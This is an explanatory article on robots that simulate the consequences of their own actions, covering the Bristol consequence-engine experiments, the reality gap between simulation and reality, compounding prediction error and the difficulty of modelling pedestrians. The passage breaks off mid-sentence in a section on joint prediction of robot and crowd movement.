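# Robots that simulate the consequences of their actions: model accuracy, the reality gap and computing limits

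## How does a consequence-predicting robot choose an action?

A consequence engine is a module in a robot's control software that simulates each action the robot could take and predicts what would happen to the robot and to people nearby. The robot uses these predictions to rule out or prefer actions before it moves. The simulation runs while the robot operates and models the robot's body, its surroundings and the people in them. Alan Winfield and colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory built the best-known version in 2014 and tested it on small robots, using other robots in place of people.

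Mobile robots that work among people usually have simpler safeguards. They move slowly, flash lights or sound alarms, and halt when a sensor detects an obstacle. Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, point out that these measures leave much of the work of avoiding collisions to people. Halting also doesn't help someone who is in danger from something other than the robot.

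Engineers have long put models inside controllers, but these are typically differential equations that describe the machine itself and treat the outside world only as a disturbance. A consequence engine simulates the outside world too. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes Vaughan and Zuluaga's 2006 robot as perhaps the first that simulated itself and its environment to avoid unsafe actions. The 2014 paper added a robot that used its predictions to protect somebody else.

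The method has stayed in the laboratory. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, wrote that no ethical robots yet worked in the real world and that none seemed likely to for some years. The idea is still current. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, imagine a care-home humanoid of 2036 that generates hypothetical outcomes and selects the safest plan, much as the Bristol robots did on a tabletop scale.

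### From tracking to action

The loop starts with the object tracker-localiser, which measures the positions of the robot and of nearby objects and people, and the speed and direction of any that are moving. These measurements set the starting state of the simulator. The simulator has three parts: a model of the world (terrain, obstacles, hazards, other moving agents), a model of the robot's body with its sensors and motors, and a copy of the robot's control program, so that the simulated robot reacts as the real one would.

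The engine then simulates the robot carrying out the first candidate action for a fixed period. Each simulated run of an action is called a rollout, and the length of simulated time it covers is its horizon. Everyone else in the scene also moves during the rollout. When it ends, the engine records what happened, especially the final positions and any collisions, then resets the simulator to the same starting state and tries the next action. An ordinary robot simulator can do most of this. Winfield (2014), in *Robots with Internal Models*, lists three additional requirements: the simulator must accept its starting state from the tracker, stop after a set time and return to the start for each action to be tested, and output the end state in a form that another program can score.

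To score each action, an action evaluator first turns the physical outcomes into numbers for danger. A separate layer, the safety/ethical logic, then applies rules for how much each individual's danger counts. Once the engine has worked through every candidate, it passes the scored actions to the robot's ordinary action selection, which picks one. In the 2014 robot, this process took half a second. The engine then started again from fresh measurements and kept nothing from the previous round.

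The engine runs alongside the robot's main control loop, so the robot can work without it. Each rollout assumes that the robot sticks to one action for the whole horizon. Blum and colleagues chose this simplification for a later version because letting the robot change actions at every step would create too many possible futures to search. The real robot can switch actions twice a second, though, and this mismatch probably contributed to the oddest result of the trials.

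### The hole in the ground

Winfield and colleagues explain the scoring with a thought experiment. A robot and a person are both heading for a hole deep enough to injure either one. The robot can stand still or move ahead to the left, straight on, or to the right. The evaluator gives each predicted outcome a danger score of 0 if it is safe, 4 for a low-speed collision, and 10 for a fall into the hole.

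| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |
| Ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | Robot collides with person |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | Robot safe, person falls |

A robot that looked only at its own column would turn left or stand still, and the person would fall. The safety/ethical logic therefore outputs the actions that are safe for the robot only if the person is equally safe whichever action the robot takes. Otherwise, it outputs the action or actions least dangerous to the person.

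Here the person's scores are 10, 10, 4 and 10. Because they differ, the second branch applies, and the robot chooses "ahead right", which has the lowest score. The robot drives into the person, which scores 4 for each of them, and the person does not reach the hole. If the person were far away and safe in every rollout, the first branch would apply and leave "ahead left" and "stand still". The robot's ordinary controller would then presumably choose "ahead left", since that moves it forward. Winfield and colleagues remark that the rule resembles Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, under which a robot may neither injure a human being nor allow one to come to harm through inaction. They do not suggest that an ethicist would call such a robot ethical.

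This rule can let the robot drive into the hole even when other actions would keep the person just as safe. Suppose the person is walking well clear of the hole and would be harmed only if the robot turned right and hit them. The person's scores are now 0, 0, 4 and 0. Because the scores differ, the second branch applies, and it outputs all three actions that score 0 for the person. These include "ahead", which puts the robot in the hole, because the branch ignores the robot's own scores. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rewrote the engine to make it suitable for model checking, the automatic and exhaustive checking of a logical property over all executions of a finite model. Their version avoids the fault by first keeping the actions that are best for humans and then, among those, keeping the ones that are best for the robot.

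The physical robot of 2014 had about 30 candidate actions instead of four, so Winfield and colleagues replaced the two-branch rule with potential functions, which give every point in a space a value that a robot can climb or descend. Each action was a move to one point on a six-by-five grid covering a square metre around the hole and the goal. One function favoured points near the robot's goal. A second, stronger function applied only when the rollouts showed another robot in danger, and it favoured points in that robot's direction. Dennis and colleagues describe the result as a weighted sum of four things: how close an action brings the robot to its goal, whether it endangers the robot, whether it endangers a human, and how close it brings the robot to the humans. The robot chose the action with the highest total.

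A weighted sum and a strict rule can select different actions. In the table above they select the same one, since adding the two danger columns gives 10, 20, 8 and 10, and "ahead right" is best either way. If the score for a collision rose from 4 to 6 for each party, however, "ahead right" would total 12. A robot that minimised the plain sum would then let the person fall, while the two-branch rule would still choose the collision. Designers can prevent this by making the weight on human danger so large that no gain elsewhere can outweigh it. According to Dennis and colleagues, the 2014 implementation used weights of that kind. Blum and colleagues did something similar, with a typical penalty for a dangerous action set at a hundred times the largest score the robot could earn by doing its task.

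The second potential function pulls the robot towards whoever is in danger. The designers therefore supplied part of the rescue strategy in advance, so the predictions should not get all the credit for a rescue. Winfield and colleagues say the function was not strictly necessary but made the robot react significantly faster.

### The three trials

The experiments used e-pucks, miniature two-wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. The hole was a virtual square with 60-centimetre sides. One robot, A (for Asimov), had the consequence engine. Another, H, was a proxy human, standing in for a person. H drove straight ahead and swerved when its infrared sensors detected an obstacle, but it had no information about the hole. The consequence engine simulated ten seconds ahead, in which time H could travel 0.7 metres and A at most one metre.

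In the first trial, robot A was alone, and the direct route to its goal led through the hole. The engine gave a lower score to every action that ended in the hole in simulation, and A went around the hole in every run.

In the second trial H set off straight for the hole, and A diverted it in every run. In a typical run, A first headed for its own goal. Four seconds in, the rollouts showed H falling into the hole, so A turned to intercept it. At 5.6 seconds A got in H's way, and H's obstacle avoidance made it swerve. A then went back to its own route and reached its goal at 14.8 seconds.

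This test is gentler than the thought experiment. Winfield has since noted that the "collision", scored 4, was in practice ordinary obstacle avoidance without contact. The rescue also worked because H had a built-in reflex to swerve. The trial shows that the loop can run in real time and produce a well-timed interception, but it provides little evidence of what would happen if a machine moved suddenly into a pedestrian's path.

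Winfield and colleagues then added a second proxy human, H2, and started both proxies at the same distance from the hole, facing it. Over 33 runs, A saved one proxy in 16, both in 3 and neither in 14. Winfield gave these counts in Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014).

In the 14 failures, A clearly had time to save one of the two proxies. The videos show A starting towards one, turning towards the other almost at once, and losing so much time that both reached the hole. Winfield calls this dithering. The set-up was symmetrical, so the two rescues scored nearly the same, and the engine ranked them again every half-second with no record of which one A had already begun. A small change in the position of A or either proxy could reverse the ranking. The rollouts could not reveal the problem, since each one simulated A keeping to its course for ten seconds. The prediction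 that heading for H would save H may have been correct about H's movement, but it was wrong about A's because A changed course.

The successes were due to noise. Physical robots never start at exactly the same place or moment, and the engine ran its rollouts only twice a second, so in some runs one round of rollouts showed danger for one proxy before the other. A could then start rescuing that proxy first. Once A had turned it away, the situation was the same as in the second trial, and three times A had enough time left to reach the other proxy.

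Winfield (2018), in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, reports the same dilemma with NAO robots, which are small humanoids. In three of five trials, the robot set off towards one proxy and then switched to the other, and he calls it "pathologically indecisive". An obvious fix is to make the robot commit to a choice for a while, but it would then act for longer on an old prediction. This matters because A's model of H was crude, and A kept the errors small as it drew near by constantly restarting its predictions from new measurements.

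Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a rule for choosing between H and H2, but declined because they considered such a rule a matter for ethics rather than engineering. That is reasonable for a question like whether to save a child before an adult, but less convincing for two identical proxies. It is hard to think of an ethical theory that prefers losing both to tossing a coin, and a robot that stuck to the result of the toss would probably have saved one of them in most of the 14 failures.

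The robot, A, relied on outside equipment for much of its sensing and computing. A Vicon motion-capture system tracked reflective markers on the robots to give A its own position and heading and those of the others, and software supplied the location of the hole. A used its own infrared sensors only to avoid obstacles at short range. The simulator, an open-source program called Stage, needed more computing power than the e-puck's small Linux board had, so it ran on a laptop connected over WiFi. The team put the rest of the engine and the action selection on the same laptop to reduce delays. They also wrote the world model in advance, so A could not respond if the environment changed. Blum and colleagues, who also used motion capture, say that an on-board camera could in principle replace the tracker, but the e-puck trials don't show how well the method works with ordinary, imperfect perception.

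### Restraint and intervention

A consequence engine can restrain the robot by removing dangerous actions and leaving the normal controller to choose among the rest. It can also make the robot drop its task and intervene when someone would otherwise come to harm.

Winfield's 2014 chapter gives an example of pure restraint. A robot has a wall to its left and a hole in front. The simulations show that going left hits the wall and going ahead ends in the hole, so the engine passes only "ahead right" and "stand still" to the controller, which chooses "ahead right" because it leads towards the goal. Winfield wrote in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014) that the engine does not tell the robot what to do but "tells it what not to do". The ethical governor that Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons also works by restraint.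 It intercepts a proposed lethal action, tests it against prohibitions and obligations taken from the laws of war, and vetoes it if it fails.

In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) surveyed the systems built by then and found that most only veto or rank actions proposed by an underlying controller. They name the consequence engine as the most obvious exception, since the experiment is designed to divert the robot from its task. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues argue that restraint alone is not enough, because doing nothing can also lead to harm.

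To intervene, the robot must also have a rescuing action among its candidates. The e-puck's grid covered the floor around the hole, so it contained points from which A could block H's path. The later NAO version tested only the few options its controller generated. Dennis and Fisher observe that the controller must therefore already have been taking ethical considerations into account implicitly. Bremner and colleagues added a separate planner that produces protective plans when the robot needs them.

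A wrong prediction also has different effects in the two jobs. Winfield argues that a robot with a restraining engine cannot be less safe than the same robot without one. If the engine classes a safe action as unsafe, the robot is only more cautious than it needs to be. If the engine classes an unsafe action as safe, the robot may carry out that action, but it would have done the same without the engine.

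This is a good argument when only one of the errors occurs, but it fails when both occur in the same round. Suppose the controller would have chosen a safe left turn. If the engine wrongly rules out the left turn and wrongly allows a dangerous right turn, the controller turns right because it has no better option left, and the engine has caused an accident. How often this would happen depends on how accurate the predictions are, so the safety of restraint also depends on the model, though less than the safety of intervention does.

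That argument does not apply to intervention. Under the two-branch rule, the robot runs into a person if its simulation predicts that the person will fall into a hole. If the person had already seen the hole and was about to stop, the robot hits them needlessly, whereas without the consequence engine it would have driven past. The ability to intervene makes the engine more useful than a veto, but it also means that a false prediction can cause harm directly.

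The choice of action therefore depends on the predictions, which need three things. The first is a world model that is accurate enough in both its starting state and its physics. Roboticists call the difference between what a simulation predicts and what physically happens the reality gap. Winfield gives two examples of how this gap could make the engine's predictions wrong. A simulated robot may fail to sense an object that is correctly in the model, or may pass through it without colliding.

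The second is a sufficiently accurate model of people. A's engine assumed that H would keep moving in a straight line at its current speed, and the experimenters had programmed H to do almost exactly that. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) judge that an adequate model of the human may be the hardest part of the design, although they expect simple models to be enough for robots with narrow jobs.

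The third is computing time, because the rollouts for every candidate action have to finish before the next decision is due. The total simulated time that fits into that interval is the robot's simulation budget. In 2014 the budget allowed about 30 actions with a ten-second horizon every half-second, and Winfield and Blackmore (2022), in *Experiments in artificial culture*, still give those figures as typical of the group's experiments. If the horizon is too short, the rollout ends before it reaches the hazard. A longer horizon can avoid this, but too long a horizon uses up time that the robot needs to test other actions or to react at all. Winfield thought that the horizon should ideally adapt to the situation, but left open how a robot would set it.

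## How far does the internal simulation depart from the real world?

The term "reality gap" goes back at least to Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey's *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), which Blum and colleagues cite for the term. A few years earlier, the roboticist Rodney Brooks had said that programs that worked on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones. Jakobi and colleagues tested whether careful simulation could avoid this. They built a simulator from measurements of the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across. They used artificial evolution to produce neural networks that steered the simulated robot, then loaded those networks onto the real one.

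The researchers ran the evolution with no random noise in the simulated sensors and motors, with the amount of noise they had measured on the real robot, and with twice that amount. Behaviour carried over best from the networks evolved with the measured amount, which averaged about 8 on a ten-point scale of similarity between simulated and real behaviour. The rest averaged between 5.4 and 6.8. The researchers gave the scores themselves and each average covers only five networks, so the individual failures are more informative. One network, evolved without noise, circled the simulated arena by turning exactly ninety degrees each time. The real robot never turned by exactly the same angle twice, and it ended up hitting things. Another network, evolved with doubled noise, needed the extra noise to drive forward, and on the real robot it mostly jittered from side to side. Both networks had evolved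 to depend on something only the simulator had.

A consequence engine also selects by simulated score, so it has a milder form of this problem. If the simulator makes a dangerous action look both safe and quick, the robot is likely to pick it. The harm depends partly on how strongly the search optimises the simulated score. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, used one simulator to design controllers for swarms of 20 e-pucks on five tasks. The evolved neural networks performed well in simulation, but on the real robots they barely beat a random walk. A method that could only combine ready-made behaviours lost much less performance, and the random walk, which had not been optimised, performed about the same in simulation and on the real robots. Choosing among 30 fixed movements is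 a far weaker search than evolving a network, so a consequence engine should be less affected.

Most research on the reality gap concerns controllers that engineers train in simulation and then transfer to a robot. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), distinguishes the reality gap from the performance gap, which is the difference between how well a given controller does in simulation and in reality. A controller trained in a poor simulator can still perform well in reality if it tolerates the differences. A consequence engine has less room for such differences because it acts directly on the simulator's predictions. Still, a prediction error matters only when it changes which action the robot chooses. An error of five centimetres, for example, is harmless if two robots will pass half a metre apart.

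### Sources of error

A rollout may start from the wrong state because the sensor data is inaccurate or out of date. Sensor errors vary with distance, lighting and surface, and depth cameras lose data at the edges of objects, but many simulators only add random noise of a fixed size. The measurements also become outdated while the engine computes, because the robot and the people around it keep moving. In half a second, an e-puck at full speed moves about 5 centimetres and a person walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 70 centimetres, so the engine has to allow for the delay.

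The robot may also move differently from its model. E-pucks are unusually easy to predict because their stepper motors are precise and they have almost no inertia. On other robots, motors respond late, gears have play, and parts wear. According to Aljalbout and colleagues, simulators rarely model the battery, although a drop in its voltage reduces the force the motors can produce. A robot at the limit of its performance may then accelerate less than its rollouts predict.

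Contact and friction are even harder to simulate. Real materials deform, and surfaces alternate between sticking and slipping. Simulators use simplified contact points and friction rules so that they run fast enough. Hasselmann and colleagues saw simulated e-puck robots slide along walls and each other where the real ones got stuck, and they blame poorly modelled friction. In an e-puck study by Blum and colleagues, the simulated robots sometimes got stuck on walls instead. They suspected that the virtual infrared sensors responded too weakly, but could not fix this and also keep the robots' paths correct.

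An object that is missing from the model causes a different kind of error, which better physics cannot correct. If someone leaves a box on a floor that the designers modelled as empty, the simulated robot drives through it in every rollout, and only the real robot's short-range sensors can prevent a collision. The model can also contain openings that do not exist. *Sim-to-Real Room-Mediated Object-Goal Navigation with ROS 2 and Nav2* (2026) cites earlier work in which simulated robots took shortcuts through space that should have been impassable. People are probably a larger source of error than any of these.

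Finally, the engine can predict the motion correctly but score it wrongly. *Physical AI* (2026) calls this an objective gap. In its example, a simulated assembly task counts as a success because a part reached the right depth, although the part would not hold in a real fixture. A robot that counts passing a person at more than 22 centimetres as safe has a similar weakness if the person is carrying something wide.

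### The calibration run

Blum and colleagues measured the gap before they tested their consequence engine. They let six e-pucks drive around an arena for 489 seconds, going straight ahead and turning away from obstacles. The motion-capture system recorded their paths while the simulator predicted each robot's movement over various lengths of time. Apart from a numerical artefact at very short times, the simulator's typical error grew steadily with the length of the prediction.

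The recorded paths did not line up with the walls of the arena. Someone had placed the tracker's calibration plate by hand, which left the tracker's coordinate system rotated by about three degrees and slightly shifted. The rotation did not change the distances between robots, but it moved the walls relative to them, by about five centimetres at one metre from the centre. The simulated robots therefore reached the walls too early or too late.

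Blum and colleagues think this misalignment most probably caused the growth in error and far outweighed the simulator's own inaccuracies. They infer this because the error grew linearly with time, whereas they would expect error from faults in the simulated physics to grow roughly with the square of time. They report no second run with the tracker realigned, so the explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. If it is right, the largest error in a carefully prepared laboratory came from measuring the starting state, and a better physics engine would not have reduced it.

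### The corridor test

In the main experiment, one e-puck had to travel two metres along a corridor one metre wide while five others, standing in for humans, moved about in it. Blum and colleagues counted the robot as in danger whenever another robot was within 22 centimetres. They repeated each run from the same starting positions with a reactive robot, which drove straight for the goal and swerved only when its infrared sensors detected something a few centimetres away. They assigned the physical robots to roles at random so that a quirk of one machine could not favour either method. They ran the experiment 54 times with real robots and 88 times in simulation.

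| Average per run | Real, reactive | Real, with engine | Simulated, reactive | Simulated, with engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in danger | 25.2% | 2.0% | 22.3% | 0.35% |
| Distance travelled | 1.93 m | 2.65 m | 1.93 m | 2.45 m |
| Time to goal | 19.6 s | 31.6 s | 25.3 s | 35.8 s |

On real robots, the engine cut the time spent in danger by more than 90%, but the robot took 61% longer and drove 37% further. Time increased more than distance because the robot sometimes stopped to let others pass. The paper's text gives these increases as about 50% and 30%, which lie between the results for real and simulated robots.

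In the simulated runs, the same program simulated both the corridor and the engine's rollouts, so there was no reality gap. The simulated robot still spent 0.35% of its time in danger, which must have had other causes, such as being boxed in. The real robot spent almost six times as large a share of its time in danger. Most of its remaining danger therefore seems to come from the reality gap, although that danger was small in absolute terms.

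That estimate is rough, partly because Blum and colleagues discarded the simulated runs in which robots got stuck on walls or on each other. This fault appeared in 10 to 20% of the purely simulated experiments. It did not occur on real robots, so leaving those runs out is defensible, but the 0.35% applies only to runs without the fault. The simulated reactive robot also took 25.3 seconds to cover the distance that the real one covered in 19.6, a discrepancy that the paper records in its table but does not explain. If the engine's rollouts were slow by the same proportion, a ten-second prediction would have placed a fast-moving robot about 20 centimetres behind its true position. However, the averages include any time the robots spent swerving, so they do not show that the error was this large.

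The conditions were also much easier than those in a hospital corridor. The motion-capture system measured positions with almost no noise. All six robots were the same model, and the engine had an exact copy of the other five robots' control program. "Danger" meant being close to another robot, and the reactive robot also avoided actual collisions. The experiment therefore shows that simulation can keep a robot farther from others when it has accurate information about where they are and how they behave, but it is much weaker evidence of how many injuries the method would prevent.

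### How errors compound

Every rollout consists of many short steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so a small error per step can become a large one by the end of the horizon. A short calculation gives an upper limit on this accumulated error.

Let e be the largest error that the simulator can make in one step if it starts from the true state. Let L be the largest factor by which a simulated step can multiply the difference between two starting states. If the prediction is already wrong by d, then after one more step it is wrong by at most Ld + e, the old error multiplied by L plus the new one. With a perfect starting measurement, the error is at most e after one step and e + Le after two. After T steps it is at most

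e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(T−1)) = e(L^T − 1)/(L − 1),

or simply eT when L = 1.

Suppose that a ten-second rollout has 20 steps of half a second and that each step adds at most one centimetre of error. If L = 1, the final error is at most 20 centimetres. If L = 1.1, it can reach about 57 centimetres, and it can pass the 22-centimetre safety distance at the thirteenth step, six and a half seconds into the rollout. If L = 0.9, old errors shrink and the total never exceeds ten centimetres. An error in the starting state can grow too. With L = 1.1, a starting error of one centimetre can add as much as 6.7 centimetres to the final error.

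On open floor, two simulated robots that start one centimetre apart with the same speed and heading stay one centimetre apart, so L is 1. Near an obstacle, that one-centimetre difference may determine whether a robot turns left or right, and the two paths then separate quickly. At the exact point where the decision changes, no finite L is large enough, so the formula gives no limit. Collisions cause the same difficulty. The predictions are therefore least reliable in close encounters, where the robot most needs them.

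The formula describes the worst case, in which every error pushes in the same direction. If the errors were independent, with a typical size of one centimetre and L = 1, they would partly cancel and the typical total after 20 steps would be about 4.5 centimetres. But a slightly slow wheel causes an error in the same direction at each step, so real errors can come close to the worst case. Safety depends on the distance between two robots, and if the prediction is wrong about both, the errors can add. Two robots predicted to pass 22 centimetres apart could then touch.

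### Re-simulation and wider margins

The simplest remedy is re-simulation, in which the engine restarts every half-second. Blum and colleagues point out that predictions improve as two robots get closer, because the engine then only has to predict the next second or two. In the example above with L = 1.1, the error for an encounter four steps away is less than five centimetres. Re-simulation cannot remove an error present in every measurement, such as one from a misaligned tracker. It also helps little when the robot has to commit early, either because it needs a long distance to brake or because it has to set off at once to reach someone in time.

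An experiment by Bremner and colleagues with NAO humanoids shows the value and limits of revising the plan often. One robot had to stop a proxy human from walking into a dangerous area. Its simulator mispredicted how long the walk would take, so the robot reached the proxy from the side instead of standing in its path. The rescue still worked because the robot revised its plan about once a second and the proxy was programmed to stop when anything came within half a metre. But the proxy walked at only two centimetres a second, whereas a pedestrian would have covered more than a metre between revisions.

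In a further trial, Bremner and colleagues added a rule that preferred meeting points where the robot would wait longer. The robot then got into the proxy's path in time, because the waiting time made up for the error in the predicted travel time. It also met the proxy much closer to the danger, though this is probably due in part to the smaller danger zones they used in this trial. They report one demonstration of each set-up.

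A margin of distance works like a margin of time. In the first NAO trials, the danger zone had a radius of one metre, but the robot treated any predicted approach within 1.5 metres as dangerous. The extra half metre allowed for mistakes in the simulation. A margin like this gives protection if it is at least as large as the error in the predicted distance.

Safety margins take up space, however. In preliminary trials, Blum and colleagues found that a safety distance of 20 centimetres was close to the largest that still let the robot through the corridor. Adding another 20 centimetres, to cover the worst case with L = 1, would probably have left it stuck at the start. A robot can also drive more slowly to become less sensitive to delays and errors in its model, which Aljalbout and colleagues list among the practical ways to reduce the gap. But the corridor experiment was meant as a step towards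 robots that can move quickly through crowds, and driving slowly conflicts with that goal.

### Calibration and randomised simulation

Engineers can also improve the simulator. They record how the robot responds to a series of commands, replay the commands in simulation, and adjust friction, mass, delays and other settings until the results agree. If no settings give a good match, they can train a neural network on the remaining differences to correct the simulator's output.

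A simulation can match a recording of the real robot even if its settings are wrong. Aljalbout and colleagues describe a robot arm pushing a block across a table. If the block is hard to push, it may be heavy, or the friction may be high, or both. Several combinations of weight and friction fit the recording equally well but can give different predictions for an unrecorded push. Correct settings also go out of date as parts wear or warm up, and settings taken from one robot may not suit another. Hasselmann and colleagues suspect that slight differences between nominally identical e-puck robots broke up the orderly movement they had seen in simulation.

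It is also unclear how much accuracy is worth having. Aljalbout and colleagues report experiments in which models that were most accurate around the best-performing actions controlled robots better than models that were equally accurate everywhere. This suggests that a consequence engine should be calibrated most carefully for close passes and movement near hazards, where errors are most likely to change the choice of action.

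Another approach is to accept that the settings are uncertain and vary them at random. Engineers who train controllers in simulation routinely do this, and call it domain randomisation. They change masses, friction, delays and sensor noise between training runs so that the controller learns to cope with the variation. The technique has helped to produce drones that beat human champions at racing. A consequence engine could do something similar by simulating each action several times with different settings and rejecting it if too many runs end badly, though ten runs per action would take ten times as much computing.

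Random variation in a simulation helps only if its range includes real-world conditions. Hasselmann and colleagues added noise to their simulator, as is standard, and their evolved networks still failed on the real robots. Varying the friction, for example, cannot make up for a box in the corridor that the simulation leaves out. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) states more generally that robustness to disturbances does not show that a simulation matches reality. In *On the use of simulation in robotics*, Choi, Crump and colleagues (2020) favoured robots that run thousands of simulations to foresee what their actions will do, but listed tedious calibration and the poor treatment of uncertainty among the main barriers. In 2025 Aljalbout and colleagues still described closing the gap as one of the most pressing challenges in robotics, despite the successes with drones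 and walking robots.

### Comparing predictions with outcomes

A robot can also check its simulator while it works, by comparing what it predicted with what then happened. Millard, Timmis and Winfield (2014), in *Run-time Detection of Faults in Autonomous Mobile Robots*, used this comparison to detect a fault in an e-puck robot, whose left wheel turned slightly too slowly. The robot drove around a circular arena 80 centimetres wide and turned away when it sensed the wall. A simulator running a copy of the robot's program predicted where a healthy robot would be after a set time. If the real robot was too far from that point, the system reported a fault.

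The predictions were accurate on open floor. Once the robot had met the wall, the simulation diverged from reality even when the robot had no fault, because the model of the infrared sensors was deliberately crude. The checking interval was therefore a compromise. Five seconds was too short for the slow wheel to have a clear effect, while at 15 seconds the divergence caused many false alarms. Ten seconds gave almost perfect results with an alarm threshold of 57 millimetres. To get these results, Millard and colleagues averaged the measured error over time, which removed brief spikes but delayed detection and could hide an intermittent fault.

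The threshold was large, allowing errors of more than a fifth of the 26 centimetres the robot travelled between checks at 2.6 centimetres a second. The cause of an alarm is also unclear, since the wheel may be slow or the floor may be more slippery than the model assumes. This may not matter much for a consequence engine at first, because its predictions are unreliable in both cases and the robot should slow down or widen its margins.

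To check its predictions against what happens, the engine would have to keep some of them from one update to the next. It could still test only the predictions for actions the robot carried out. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a left turn is dangerous, the robot doesn't turn left and the mistake stays hidden. The same problem arises when the robot steps into someone's path to keep them out of a hole, because nobody can then observe whether that person would have walked into it.

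## How well must the robot predict people?

In the corridor experiment, the consequence engine had an exact copy of the program that steered the other robots. No such program is available for a person, so designers have to write a simplified model of how the person behaves. Vanderelst and Winfield did this for their experiments with two NAO humanoids, one running the engine and the other acting as the proxy human.

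The arena measured 3 by 2.5 metres and held two small tables, A and B, either of which the experimenters could declare dangerous. The human model assumed that the person walks in a straight line to a goal, is less safe the closer they get to the dangerous table, stops when the robot is within half a metre, and prefers the robot to obey orders. The robot inferred the goal by comparing the direction of the proxy's gaze with the direction of each table and choosing the table with the smaller angle. Gaze was a reliable clue because the proxy always turned its head towards its goal.

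The robot could go to A, to B, or to one of three evenly spaced points on the proxy's predicted path. It discarded any point that the proxy would reach first. In each rollout both robots moved in straight lines, and if they came within half a metre of each other, both stopped. The engine then took the proxy's final distance d from the dangerous table, in metres, and calculated a safety score:

S = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

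The score was 0.08 at the table, 0.5 at 25 centimetres and 0.92 at 50 centimetres. If the score was above 0.75 (more than 36 centimetres away), the robot ranked the action by its own safety and by whether the action followed an order. Otherwise, the robot used only the proxy's score. Vanderelst and Winfield chose the constants arbitrarily and report that other values gave similar behaviour.

They ran four experiments with the same code. When the robot's own goal was the dangerous table and the proxy stood still, the robot went to the safe table instead. When the proxy told it aloud to go to the dangerous table, it obeyed. When the proxy walked towards danger, the robot stepped into its path, ending up closer to the danger than the proxy did, and then continued to its own goal. In the last experiment, the proxy ordered the robot to one table and walked towards danger at the other. The robot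 stopped the proxy first and then carried out the order. An earlier version of the paper, *An architecture for ethical robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016), adds a control in which the proxy's destination was declared safe. The robot let the proxy walk on and followed the order at once, so the predicted danger had triggered the intervention.

As in the e-puck trials, the experimenters programmed the proxy to behave as the model assumed, so the results don't show how often the model would correctly predict what a person does.

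### When the person departs from the model

If a person looks at the safe table but walks to the dangerous one, the engine infers the wrong goal, predicts no danger and leaves the robot where it is. If the person glances at the dangerous table while walking past it, the robot blocks someone who was never at risk. A person who turns halfway can cause either error. New measurements correct these errors, but at about one update a second, the correction may come too late for someone walking at a normal pace.

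If the proxy hurries, the robot can be too slow to rescue it, even if it predicts the proxy's movement perfectly. The robot could walk at 8 centimetres a second and the proxy at only 3. If an interception point is 1 metre ahead of the proxy and 1.5 metres from the robot, the proxy needs 33 seconds to reach it and the robot 19. If the proxy doubles its speed, it arrives after 17 seconds, so the engine discards the point. Once the engine has discarded all three points, the two tables are the only options left.

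The robot needlessly blocks someone who has come to repair a dangerous machine, just as it blocks the person who had already seen the hole. Winfield describes a remedy used in some of the experiments, in which the robot calls out "danger!" and, if the proxy answers "ok, understood", reclassifies it from irresponsible to responsible and lets it pass. Asking is clearly better than guessing what the person knows, if there is time. However, a person at walking pace covers 2.8 metres during a two-second exchange, and someone who answers without listening loses the robot's protection.

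The rescue depends on the assumption that the person will stop, but they may walk around a small robot. Every rollout would still show them stopping, so the robot would rate its blocking position as a success until they had passed. The scoring also lets safety override any order, so a competent adult could not order the robot out of the way.

### Intentions and reactions

Better measurements help a robot predict physics because the present state of a wheel or a floor largely determines what happens next. But two people with the same position, speed and heading may do different things a second later because one has just remembered something, and the robot can't tell them apart by their movement until their paths separate.

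People also respond to the robot. A pedestrian may slow down, step aside or come closer to look at it. Each rollout contains a different robot action, so the forecast for the person should differ between rollouts too. Recordings of people walking among other people don't directly show how they would react to a robot.

Winfield saw a simple version of this problem when two robots, each with a consequence engine, approached each other head-on. Each engine assumed that the other robot would continue in its current direction. In four of five runs they passed without difficulty, usually because one turned first. In the fifth, both acted on their predictions at the same moment, which made both predictions false. They turned into each other's path and did a brief "dance", like two strangers meeting on a pavement.

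An engine could instead simulate the other robot's engine, but that engine would contain a simulation of the first, and so on, so the designers would have to limit the depth. Two identical robots simulating each other to the same depth could still make matching choices, so a convention such as keeping right may work better than deeper simulation. Five runs are too few to estimate how often the dance occurs.

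### The freezing robot

A robot that accounts for uncertainty may find no safe path through a crowd. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, called this the freezing robot problem. Once the surroundings are complex enough, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

One cause is that uncertainty grows with time. If a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second might veer by up to 25 degrees, their position after 4.8 seconds could be 2.8 metres to either side of a straight path. The possible positions of a few such people are enough to block a wide hall. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) calls this growth an uncertainty explosion. The natural response is to predict each person more precisely.

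Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that predicting each person's path separately works only in sparse crowds. If several people walk towards the robot shoulder to shoulder, it will find no gap, even if it knows exactly where each of them would go in its absence. A gap appears only because people make room for someone who approaches, and separate predictions leave this out. Detours can also be harmful. In one cafeteria run, a robot that did not expect people to cooperate hit a wall while trying to make way for them.

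Joint prediction of the robot and the crowd is Trautman's answer. The planner assigns a probability to each combination of paths, one for the robot and one for every person:

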